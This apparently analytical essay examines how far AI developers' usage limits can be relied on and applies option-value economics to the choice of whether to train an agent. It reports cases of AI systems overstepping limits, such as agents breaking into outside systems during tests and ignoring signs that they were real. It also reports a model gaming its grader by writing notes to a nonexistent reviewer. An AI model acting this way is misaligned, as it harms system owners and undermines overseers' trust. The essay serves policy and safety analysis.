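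Organizations can depend on a model more heavily than individuals do. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has processed up to 300 billion word fragments a month with the company's models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses OpenAI's Daybreak tool to protect civilian infrastructure. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare among the companies that will use the models to defend their customers. If OpenAI discovered a serious fault in one of these models, cutting off access would protect the public from it but could leave defenders without a tool they rely on.

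The developer loses money too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The features it has most reason to restrict are therefore among those it most wants to sell. Customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless request, but a harmful request that gets through may never be discovered, so complaints mostly push a developer to loosen its limits.

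Competitors add to the pressure. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's report that some security researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue because attackers can use models with published weights and remove their safeguards. This argument is reasonable when the rival model is as strong, which a developer can test, as Anthropic did in June. It is much less convincing when it relies on a prediction, because every company can use the others' future models as a reason not to tighten its own limits.

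Tightening limits can't take back answers that rivals have already collected for distillation, but it can make further collection harder. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's record of its reasoning, which is a known way to extract that reasoning. Existing accounts could still do this until a later model, because an immediate change would have broken some customers' software. Anyone who had opened an account for distillation before September therefore kept the feature too.

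### Where limits on use do not apply

A filter on a public product doesn't restrict the model when the developer runs it without the filter. Developers do this regularly, because they can't measure a model's hacking skill if a filter blocks every attempt. They also run new models for months during training and use them for their own work before any customer can use them.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test inside the company. OpenAI says its later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the limits were good enough but did not apply where the agents were running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning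 runs, and had not monitored all the other training and testing in which models could use tools.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic had deliberately removed the hacking safeguards for evaluation, and an outside evaluator's test environment that was supposed to be closed had been left connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5, also without its safeguards, took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access.

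Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the test arrangements and the models. Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, with little to catch a setup error. Its early findings suggest that the models explained away signs that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The test instructions had told the models they had no internet access, which may have encouraged them to explain away those signs. Anthropic had not finished its investigation when it published this.

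When a developer switches off the limits, more depends on how the model was trained to behave. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with hard tasks and bait that a model could attack instead of solving them. Without its public safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI could design both the training and the test around a known incident. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, so good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next.

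Developers can also undo some bad training before a model is finished. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist, apparently to get a better score. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the practice tasks and resumed training. It had caught this fault early, and reversing the training took less time than it later needed to improve a filter.

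Both companies have since extended their limits to internal work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

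Anthropic's new classifier for internal hacking tests blocks an attempt to escape before the command runs. The company has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, which gives a developer a reason to leave out less important work.

### Questions to ask about any limit

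A developer, regulator or customer can use four questions to judge how far a particular limit can be relied on.

1. Who can change it? Anthropic could relax its filters alone, but in June it needed the government's approval to restore access. For published weights the answer is anyone with a copy. It also matters whether the people who approve a loosening are responsible for sales, and whether users or outside testers can see that the limit exists.

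2. How fast can it change in each direction? A developer should measure this by rehearsal, because switching off a model takes hours while training a more precise filter can take two months. The rehearsal should include cutting off one group of customers and keeping the rest, which Anthropic could not do with foreign nationals.

3. What persists after tightening? Saved answers and distilled models do, so the developer should know how long it can still find out what it gave away. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, it deletes almost all records after a month, so a distillation campaign discovered in September may have left little trace of what it collected in June.

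4. Does it cover training, testing and the developer's own staff? Where a test requires the limit to be off, the developer should name what replaces it, such as a closed network that somebody has checked before the run or a monitor that can stop the agent. The same question applies to trusted customers. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing its safety practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without the hacking filter, nearly three months after it first gave them the model.

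## Calculating the value of waiting

The third premise in the argument for caution was that people should take more care over irreversible steps than reversible ones. In the 1970s economists found a way to calculate how much more. Their calculation assumes that the step is certain to be permanent, but training becomes permanent only if a copy of the weights gets out of the developer's control. Applying the calculation to the choice between training an agent and waiting therefore also requires the probability that this happens.

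### Wild land and a ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a planner could develop now or later. Development can't be undone, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth if it stays wild. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain future value with its average and compared the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, says that generations of analysts, himself included, had used this method. Henry showed that it leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the planner doesn't mind risk.

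Suppose that next year a piece of wild land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and that developed land will be worth 40 in either case. The wild land is worth 50 on average, so a planner who goes by averages would develop today if doing so brought in more than 10 this year. But a planner who waits until next year can keep the land wild if it is worth 100 and develop it for 40 if it is worth nothing, which comes to 70 on average. Developing today therefore makes sense only if it brings in more than 30 this year. The difference between the two thresholds, 20, is the option value.

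With N for next year's value if the land stays wild and D for its value if somebody develops it, the formula in Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, amounts to

option value = E[max(N, D)] − max(E[N], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term averages the best choices a planner could make after hearing the news, and the second is the best single choice without it. The first can't be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

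Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year without replanting, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. A planner who compared only these expected benefits would develop at once for any immediate gain, however small. Once the planner includes the option value of $0.328 billion, the immediate gain has to be larger than that amount to justify developing. The option value is only about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development.

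Waiting has value only if a step can't be undone, its consequences are uncertain, and information about them arrives before the next decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay has no value if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the step. In their example, it comes from research on the plant, which doesn't require clearing the land. An AI developer may be able to learn some things about an agent only by building it, so that case needs separate treatment.

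### From land to factories

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck had explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that companies cannot get most of their investment spending back, but can usually delay it. Fisher describes the book's simplest case, in which a company decides whether to build a factory that will make one item a year forever.

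In an illustrative example, the factory costs 1,000 and the item sells for 100 this year. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in 100 this year and, on average, 100 a year after that. That income is worth 1,100 today, so the expected profit is 100. If the company waits a year, it builds only if the price rises. The factory is then worth 1,650 and the profit is 650. The chance of this is 50%, so the expected profit from waiting is 325, or about 295 when discounted by a year. That is almost three times the expected profit from building now.

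Dixit and Pindyck count the lost chance to wait as part of the cost of building. Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the one used for decisions about wild land. The OECD chapter, citing later work by Traeger, treats the two as related but distinct. The disagreement doesn't affect a developer that compares complete plans, each including the best response to what it later learns, because the totals already contain the option value and adding it again would count it twice. For this reason, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against treating it as a separate benefit. They describe it as a shadow tax, needed only as a correction when an analysis has left out the chance to learn.

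An irreversible action may still be worth taking if its immediate benefits outweigh the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". The OECD chapter mentions a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits properly. For a developer, those costs and benefits depend on what the agent earns, how much harm it does and how likely a copy is to escape.

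### When better news favours the less flexible choice

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines whether a decision maker who expects to learn more should keep more flexibility. It compares people who face the same uncertainty but expect better or worse information before their next decision. It confirms the idea for an all-or-nothing step that also fixes the next decision. In that case, anyone who would hold off when expecting poor information would also hold off when expecting good information.

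When choices are a matter of degree, the result can reverse. Epstein considered someone who divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return. Savings from the second earn an uncertain one, and the person may learn something about it before deciding how much to save. Because spending is irreversible, the prospect of better information can encourage saving, which is the flexible choice. But it can also encourage spending now, because someone who will be able to invest wisely later can worry less about the future.

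Which effect is larger depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value to the person, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. When it is below 1, the prospect of better information increases saving. At exactly 1, the prospect makes no difference, and above 1 it reduces saving.

Suppose money saved in the second period is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter, and there is otherwise no interest. A person with a risk aversion of one half saves 71.9% of their wealth in the first period if they won't know the return before investing, and 73.8% if they will. With a risk aversion of 2, knowing the return in advance lowers the share from 71.1% to 70.3%.

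Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a company that orders machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning something about that price. Better information leads the company to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the usual result holds much more widely than Epstein's examples suggest. They judge a choice by how close it comes to the point that leaves the most room for later decisions. On that definition, they find only two real exceptions, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, which later restated the argument, still accepts that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings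 model means high risk aversion.

A developer chooses how many long tasks to train on, as well as whether to train on them at all. Hanemann's 1989 paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when land can be partly developed. Like Epstein's saver, a developer might reason that good tests will be available next year, so it can train on more long tasks this year. That reasoning may be sound, but only if the tests arrive and the developer can act on them. The example below covers only all-or-nothing training, where the theory is clearest.

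### Three plans for one agent

A company must decide whether to train its pretrained model into an agent. There is a 30% chance that the agent would be dangerous (p = 0.3). Whatever the company does this year, it will know for certain before next year whether the agent would be dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, and one unit can stand for $100 million.

Full use of the agent earns 10 a year. Restricted use earns b = 4 a year and does no harm.

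Full use of a dangerous agent causes harm worth 40 a year. If the company trains the agent this year, there is a 5% chance (c = 0.05) that an uncontrolled copy appears during the year. If the agent is dangerous, that copy does harm worth L = 100. Next year the company uses the agent fully if it is safe and deletes it if it is dangerous.

| Plan | Agent is safe (70%) | Agent is dangerous (30%) | Average |
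|---|---|---|---|
| Train and use fully | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 40 − 5 = −35 | 3.5 |
| Train and restrict | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 9.5 |
| Wait, then train if safe | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 7 |

The 5 in the dangerous column is the expected loss from a copy, 0.05 × 100. Training the agent and restricting its use scores best, 2.5 ahead of waiting, which is well ahead of full use. On these figures, the company should be bold about training and cautious about use, the reverse of the argument's conclusion.

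The average for the second plan includes a 1.5% chance that the agent is dangerous and a copy escapes, in which case the total is −96. A company or government that gives such bad outcomes more weight than the average does would want a margin larger than 2.5.

Restricted use of a dangerous agent would still earn 4, but keeping its weights for another year would bring another 5% chance of a copy, this time of an agent that the company knows to be dangerous. The average loss from that risk is 5, so deleting the agent is better.

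### The rule

Training under limits brings in b this year, risks a copy, and allows full use next year if the agent is safe:

b − p × c × L + (1 − p) × 10

Waiting earns only the last term, (1 − p) × 10. Subtracting one from the other leaves b − p × c × L, so training under limits beats waiting when

b > p × c × L

In the example, 4 is greater than 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5. The two sides are equal when c = b / (p × L), which is 13.3%. If a copy would do ten times as much harm (L = 1,000), the break-even value of c falls to 1.3%, so a company with a 5% chance of losing control of a copy should wait.

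| Harm from a copy (L) | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ($10 billion) | 40% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 ($100 billion) | 4% | 1.3% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 ($1 trillion) | 0.4% | 0.13% | 0.067% |

Each cell gives the highest chance of an uncontrolled copy at which training under limits is still worthwhile.

The land problem has a similar rule. In a simple two-outcome version that Fisher and Hanemann discuss, developing immediately is right when this year's gain exceeds the probability of a bad outcome times the loss it would bring. The rule for training adds only the term c, because developing land is certain to cause the loss if things go badly, while training causes the loss from a copy only if one escapes. If a company publishes the weights at once, c = 1, so the two rules are the same and the gain would have to exceed 30.

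The rule leaves out the news because the news doesn't change the gap between the two plans. Suppose the company would learn nothing before next year. Full use would then be a bad bet in both years, and its best choice next year would be restricted use, worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Training under limits would total 5 over the two years and waiting 2.5, so the gap would still be 2.5. The news raises the value of both plans by 4.5, because a company that has trained an agent under limits can respond to it as well as one that has waited. Option value is therefore a reason to wait only to the extent that a copy might escape, since no later decision can recover it.

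That conclusion depends on the company responding to bad news. Suppose that, under pressure from customers, it might move to full use next year anyway. In the 30% of cases where the agent is dangerous, each such mistake would mean a loss of 35. If the chance of the mistake is above about 24%, waiting is better, provided that a company that had waited would not then train the dangerous agent. The suspension of Fable 5 offers little reassurance that a company would respond on its own, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

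*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) gives a rule of similar form for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A limited pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the ability it builds exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari works for a venture investment firm. The paper's model, like the one here, leaves out competition.

### What the numbers rest on

**The chance of danger.** No one can calculate p from a record of similar agents. Even the previous model is a poor guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor behaved very differently in OpenAI's bait test. The estimate also has to cover both an agent's own misbehavior and its misuse by people. An agent that behaves well on its developer's servers might still be very useful to a criminal who has a copy. In the rule, p is the chance that a copy would do harm, which may be much higher than the chance that the developer's own use would.

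With the other figures unchanged, the best plan depends on p. Below 15%, full use is best, because restriction gives up 6 a year to avoid a smaller expected harm. Between 15% and 80%, the company should train and restrict, and above 80% it should wait.

If L is 1,000, full use is best below about 11% and waiting is best above that, so the middle plan is never best. The example assumes that a copy is equally likely under full and restricted use, so restriction lowers earnings without reducing the largest risk. In reality, serving fewer customers makes distillation harder, which would make the middle plan the best choice in some cases, but it does little to prevent theft.

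**The value of restricted use.** A limit that affects only a few dangerous requests sacrifices little of a model's value. With filters like Fable 5's, which didn't affect most sessions, b would be close to 10. It would be much lower if only selected partners could use the model, as with Mythos Preview.

The example also assumes that limits prevent all the harm. If some harm still occurs, the company should subtract it from b. Training under limits is then better than waiting only if the limits prevent at least 79% of the harm that full use would do. A company that can't show this should not use the figure 4. The 79% has to cover harm from testing and internal use, where the public limits may be switched off.

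**The cost of training.** The example treats training as free. If it costs K, a company that trains now pays K for certain, while one that waits pays only if the agent turns out to be safe. The rule becomes

b > p × (c × L + K)

As in the factory problem, the company can't get the money back. The hypothetical company would spend $100 million (one unit) on agentic training, which changes little. If it had to spend more than about $830 million (8.3 units), waiting would be better, even with only a 5% chance of a copy.

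**The chance of a copy.** The 5% figure covers theft, leaks and distillation together, and there is no firm evidence for an exact number. The rule depends on the chance of a copy if the agent is dangerous. That could be higher than the overall chance, because an agent that ignores its limits might help to spread its own weights, or an agent that is good at hacking might attract more skilled thieves. Suppose the chance is 15% if the agent is dangerous and 0.7% if it is safe. The overall chance is still 5%, but the company should wait, because 15% is above the break-even of 13.3%.

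The example assumes that the company learns the truth for certain. Suppose it instead has a test that catches 80% of dangerous agents and never raises a false alarm. Next year is then worth 4.9 instead of 7, counting a new 5% chance of a copy. If the test catches fewer than about 59% of dangerous agents, the company should keep the limits on even when an agent passes. A weak test therefore has almost no option value. METR's task set lacks long tasks, which shows that a good test for agents may be far off.

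A reliable test would be worth more if its result came before training. The company would then earn 20 with a safe agent and nothing with a dangerous one, an average of 14. That is 4.5 more than its best plan without the test, so it should be willing to pay up to $450 million for the test.

The company receives b, but most of L falls on other people. If the company counted only a tenth of L, the chance of a copy at which training breaks even would rise from 13.3% to 133%. Because that is above 100%, the company would train however poor its security was. A regulator counting all of L could reach the opposite decision from the same facts.

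### When nobody can bound the loss

All of this depends on L having a plausible upper limit. A copy of a capable agent might do nothing worse than help with fraud, or it might help someone cause a pandemic. With the example's other figures, the decision changes at L = 267, or about $27 billion, and a severe pandemic could cost far more.

Using an average for L doesn't solve the problem if the worst cases are bad enough. Suppose a copy of a dangerous agent has a 90% chance of doing harm worth 100, a 9% chance of 1,000, a 0.9% chance of 10,000, and so on, with each outcome ten times as bad and a tenth as likely as the last. Every outcome adds 90 to the average, so the average grows without limit as the list gets longer. An analyst who stops after two outcomes gets 180 and concludes that the company should train, but including the third raises the average to 270 and changes the conclusion to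 waiting. The decision then depends on an outcome with a probability of less than 1%, which nobody can estimate well.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that optimisation is the wrong approach altogether when the harm from an error has no limit and can't be undone. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes that they can't reverse. This argument has some force, because a calculation is no use as a guide if its answer changes with each extra line.

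But an unlimited L rules out much more than Li's argument needs. Any chance of danger and of a copy, however small, would then outweigh any benefit. That would forbid training this year, and also next year after good news, unless the news were perfect. With the test that catches 80% of dangerous agents, a passed test still leaves a 7.9% chance of danger, so if L is above about 1,730, the company shouldn't train even after a passed test. Option value no longer matters, because no news that the company could realistically get would change its decision. Someone who assumes an unlimited L is therefore arguing for never training, and should defend that position.

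The OECD chapter discusses a milder form of the problem in climate policy, where the scale, probability and timing of a catastrophe may all be unknown. Waiting can still help if it reveals something about the probabilities. The chapter also notes that waiting has irreversible consequences, since the climate keeps warming in the meantime. The same is true of waiting to train AI if rivals keep training.

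A company that can't put an upper limit on L can still use the rule by estimating b, p and c, working out the L at which its decision would change, and asking whether anyone can rule out harm on that scale. Better security lowers c and raises that threshold by the same factor. Cutting the chance of a copy from 5% to 0.5% moves the threshold from 267 to 2,667, or from $27 billion to $267 billion. The company has far more influence over c than over how much damage a stranger could do with a copy.

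## When waiting costs more than it saves

The example assumed that a company would still find out whether its agent would be dangerous if it delayed training for a year, that no competitor was building a similar agent, and that the delay would cost the company only that year's earnings. Under these assumptions, training the agent and restricting its use was better than waiting if the chance of an uncontrolled copy (c) was below 13.3%. Opponents of delay dispute all three assumptions, and changing each one in the example shows how much it matters.

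### Dangers that only a finished agent reveals

The planner in Arrow and Fisher's problem learns what wild land is worth whether or not anyone develops it. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, considered cases where what the planner learns depends on development. For instance, a planner may have to build a road into a forest to find out how many visitors the forest would attract.

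In the earlier land example, wild land would be worth either 100 or nothing next year, and developed land 40. If no news arrives until somebody builds, leaving all the land alone is worth only 50 on average, down from 70. Now suppose that developing a tenth of the land reveals the value of the rest. The developed tenth is worth 4, and the planner can then choose the better use for the other nine tenths, which are worth 63 on average. The total is 67, so the planner should develop a tenth even if it earns nothing this year. Developing everything still requires a gain of more than 30 this year, the same threshold as before. If the land can't be divided, the news comes too late to use and the threshold falls to 10.

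Fisher and Hanemann replied to arguments of this kind in 1987. They found the conclusion that option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about how people learn. They also attributed one claim that option value could be negative to confusing it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative.

An AI developer is better placed than the planner because it can delete an agent it has trained, provided no copy has escaped. It can therefore finish training the agent and still use what it learns. Some dangers seem to appear only in a finished agent. OpenAI discovered how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved by testing it, and Anthropic could not measure Opus 5's hacking skill until general training had produced that skill.

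Suppose, then, that only training reveals whether the agent is dangerous. A company that waits will know no more next year than it does today, so it will have to restrict the agent then, and will earn 4. If it has also used the year to make its weights impossible to copy, waiting is worth 4 instead of 7. Training under limits now is still worth

4 + 7 − 30c

where 30c is the expected loss from a copy. That is more than 4 as long as c is below 23.3%.

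Perfect security within a year is a generous assumption. If security stays the same, waiting is worth only 2.5 when c is 5%. When c is above 13.3%, a company that waited would do best never to train, so waiting would be worth nothing. Training now would then be better until c reaches 36.7%, though the company would in effect be running an experiment it could lose control of.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

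Economists have applied both kinds of learning to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that many industries could adopt while society learns about its risks over time. In the model, the best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Companies adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps, but generally can't achieve the best outcome.

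Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes that regulators discover harms through real use. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and society can react to them. The case is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the market.

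Gans's argument is about using agents, and it applies only partly to training them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, so the company learned about that danger without selling the agent to anyone. Developers can learn about dangers like this by training agents under limits, but they can't learn that way whether an agent will put people out of work, because a locked-down agent doesn't replace any workers.

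Suppose the danger in the example appears only when customers use the agent fully. Restricting it in both years is worth 5, and full use from the start is worth 3.5, so giving every customer full use in order to learn is still a mistake. But the company could give full use to 5% of its customers and restrict the rest. If the harm is in proportion to the number of customers, this lowers the first year's value by only 0.3, and the company learns whether the agent is dangerous before the second year. The plan is worth 9.2. A trial is worse than restricting everyone in both years only if it includes more than three quarters of the customers.

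A small trial works only if it shows what wide use would do. A trial could plausibly show this for harms such as an agent deleting people's files, but much less so for misinformation or unemployment, which depend on how many people use the technology at once. Gans's case for speed is strongest for harms that depend on scale in this way.

Years without an incident are the weakest evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe how a developer can become a little more confident each year because nothing terrible has happened. They call this weak optimism and show that it can make outcomes arbitrarily bad if a regulator relies on a tax on research. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous agent has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in any year. After one quiet year, the chance that the agent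 is dangerous falls only to 27.8%. By the earlier calculation, a company should keep its limits on unless a test catches at least 59% of dangerous agents, and it would take nine quiet years to provide evidence that strong.

A cautious company can also learn a good deal from the experience of less cautious ones. For example, every developer could read about the Hugging Face break-in without having caused it. If all companies wait, they will have to get their information from better tests and from research on weaker models.

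### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A technology's level represents how far a company has developed it or how widely it has deployed it. Raising the level produces information, and so does the passage of time. The two can interact, as when a side effect of heavy use becomes visible only after several years.

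A company chooses the level and a regulator sets the rules. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager to go ahead, because others suffer part of the harm or because it gets a large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how eager it is, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

The regulator can set a cap that rises over time. It works out how quickly it would raise the level if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has, and makes that path the maximum. Below the cap, the company does as it likes and pays nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit because the cap for each date depends on the evidence available by then.

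The proof first shows that the regulator cannot guarantee itself more than it would get by running the technology directly, because the company might know nothing extra. It then shows that the cap never does worse than that. A company that goes slower than the cap has either had bad news or wants to be able to respond to bad news later. Since the company is keener on the technology than the regulator, whatever persuades it to slow down would also persuade the regulator, so any departure from the regulator's plan is an improvement or makes no difference. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only rule among those with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

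In the example, a regulator running the company would allow training under limits this year, and full use next year if the agent proved safe. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would want full use from the start. Even a dangerous agent would be worth about 6 a year to the company, so it would keep using the agent after learning of the danger. The cap prevents this only if the regulator allows no more than its own evidence supports. If the regulator learns nothing, it has to leave the cap at restricted use, and the public loses most of the value of a safe agent.

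The result assumes that nobody can scale the technology back because, as the 2024 paper argues, once people have learned how to build bombs, they will always know how. This assumption holds for published weights but not for an agent that only its developer has. If a company could lower the level of the technology again, trying a higher one would be less dangerous, so reversibility strengthens Gans's case for speed. A speed limit calculated from this model would be about right for publishing an agent but too strict for training one under good security.

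The model also has only one company. A slower pace always benefits the regulator in the model because no one abroad takes advantage of it.

### When a rival would train anyway

A company with a 20% chance of losing control of a copy should wait, according to the original rule. But it might object that if agents of this kind are dangerous, somebody else's copy will do the same damage whatever it decides. Let q be the chance of that. The company's own copy then matters only when no other one has already caused the loss, so the rule becomes

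b > p × c × (1 − q) × L

With q at 50%, the break-even value of c doubles to 26.7%, and the company should train. The table gives the break-even values for other cases, again with b = 4 and p = 30%.

| Chance that the loss happens anyway (q) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 0.67% |

The argument from rivals is weaker when the stakes are high. For the argument to hold, a company with a 5% chance of a copy and a possible loss of 1,000 would need to be at least 73% sure that the loss would happen anyway.

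The argument that a rival will train the agent anyway also requires that the company's copy cause no additional or earlier damage. If two criminal groups with a copy each would do twice as much damage as one, the rival's copy doesn't justify the company's. If the rival is a year behind, the company's copy brings the damage forward by a year, before anyone has prepared for it. People often cite rivals with weaker agents, but those don't support the argument either.

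The company's choice can also change q, because rivals learn from its work. Suppose q is 50% if the company trains and 30% if it waits. Waiting is then better even if the company's own weights could never leak. In the example, waiting is better whenever training adds more than 13.3 percentage points to the total chance of the loss, by any route.

Companies that reason this way can also bring about the situation they expect. Take four companies, each with a 20% chance of a copy if it trains, and suppose that their agents are either all dangerous or all safe. If the other three wait, training adds 20 points to the chance of the loss, which is over the limit, so the fourth should wait. If the other three train, the chance of the loss is already 49% and the fourth adds only about 10 points, so it should train. Each company's choice is right given what it expects of the others, so their expectations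 determine whether they all train or all wait. When all four train, together they earn 16 more this year, but the expected loss is 17.7.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the same point about countries racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival will rush, you have reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so it can easily be better to hold back as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does.

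Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how much each side dislikes losing. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 100, a world the rival leads is worth X, and a shared world is worth the average of the last two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (100 + X) / 2, so holding back is better when X is above about 11. A government that thinks a world led by its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction will rush whatever the rival does.

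Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, predicting that the other side will defect can make it defect. This applies when each side bases its estimate of q on a guess about the other's choice, and each can see or guess what the other is planning. It doesn't apply to a rival that would train no matter what others did, perhaps because its leaders don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a rival would make the situation worse than either game. A company that says it trains only because of its rivals should at least welcome a rule that binds both it and them. If it opposes such a rule, its rivals are probably not the only reason.

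### What a lost year takes with it

Delay also causes permanent losses. The example included only a year's earnings from restricted use, but customers may gain more from an agent than they pay for it. If restricted use is worth another 5 to them, b rises to 9 and the break-even rises to 30%. A regulator should count that benefit, even though a company may overlook it.

By contrast, much of the loss from falling behind competitors is private. Suppose competitors win customers while the company waits, so that a safe agent earns it 7 next year instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 4.9, and the break-even rises to 20.3%. But customers who switch still get an agent, so a regulator should count this loss only where it matters who is ahead, for example because the competitor is less careful.

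A delay can also deprive defenders of a tool. If Anthropic had never trained Claude Mythos Preview, its partners could not have used it to search their software for flaws. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of causing the loss anyway, and defenders with a restricted agent could reduce the damage by a fifth, whoever caused it. Training under limits would then be better than waiting as long as c is below about 58%.

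Time can also help defenders, but only if someone uses it to look for remedies. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that may change from harmful to safe as researchers and governments find remedies. They assume that making the technology safe is no easier, and may be harder, once it is in wide use. In the example, suppose a year's safety research has a 50% chance of making a dangerous agent safe, but only if the company has not trained it yet. Waiting is worth 8.5, and the break-even falls to 8.3%. If the same remedy also works on an agent that already exists, the break-even stays at 13.3%. Anthropic retrained a bad habit out of Mythos Preview while the model was in development, which suggests that some remedies work on agents that already exist.

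The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that people alive today should accept only a short slowdown in AI development. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, then with every year of delay, more people would die before they could benefit. On this view, a high initial risk doesn't by itself justify a long pause, because the length of the pause should depend on how fast the risk falls.

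Carlsmith accepts that framework but concludes that it supports a longer delay. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. The estimate depends on what happens during the delay, since waiting becomes riskier if weaker AI makes engineered pandemics more likely every year.

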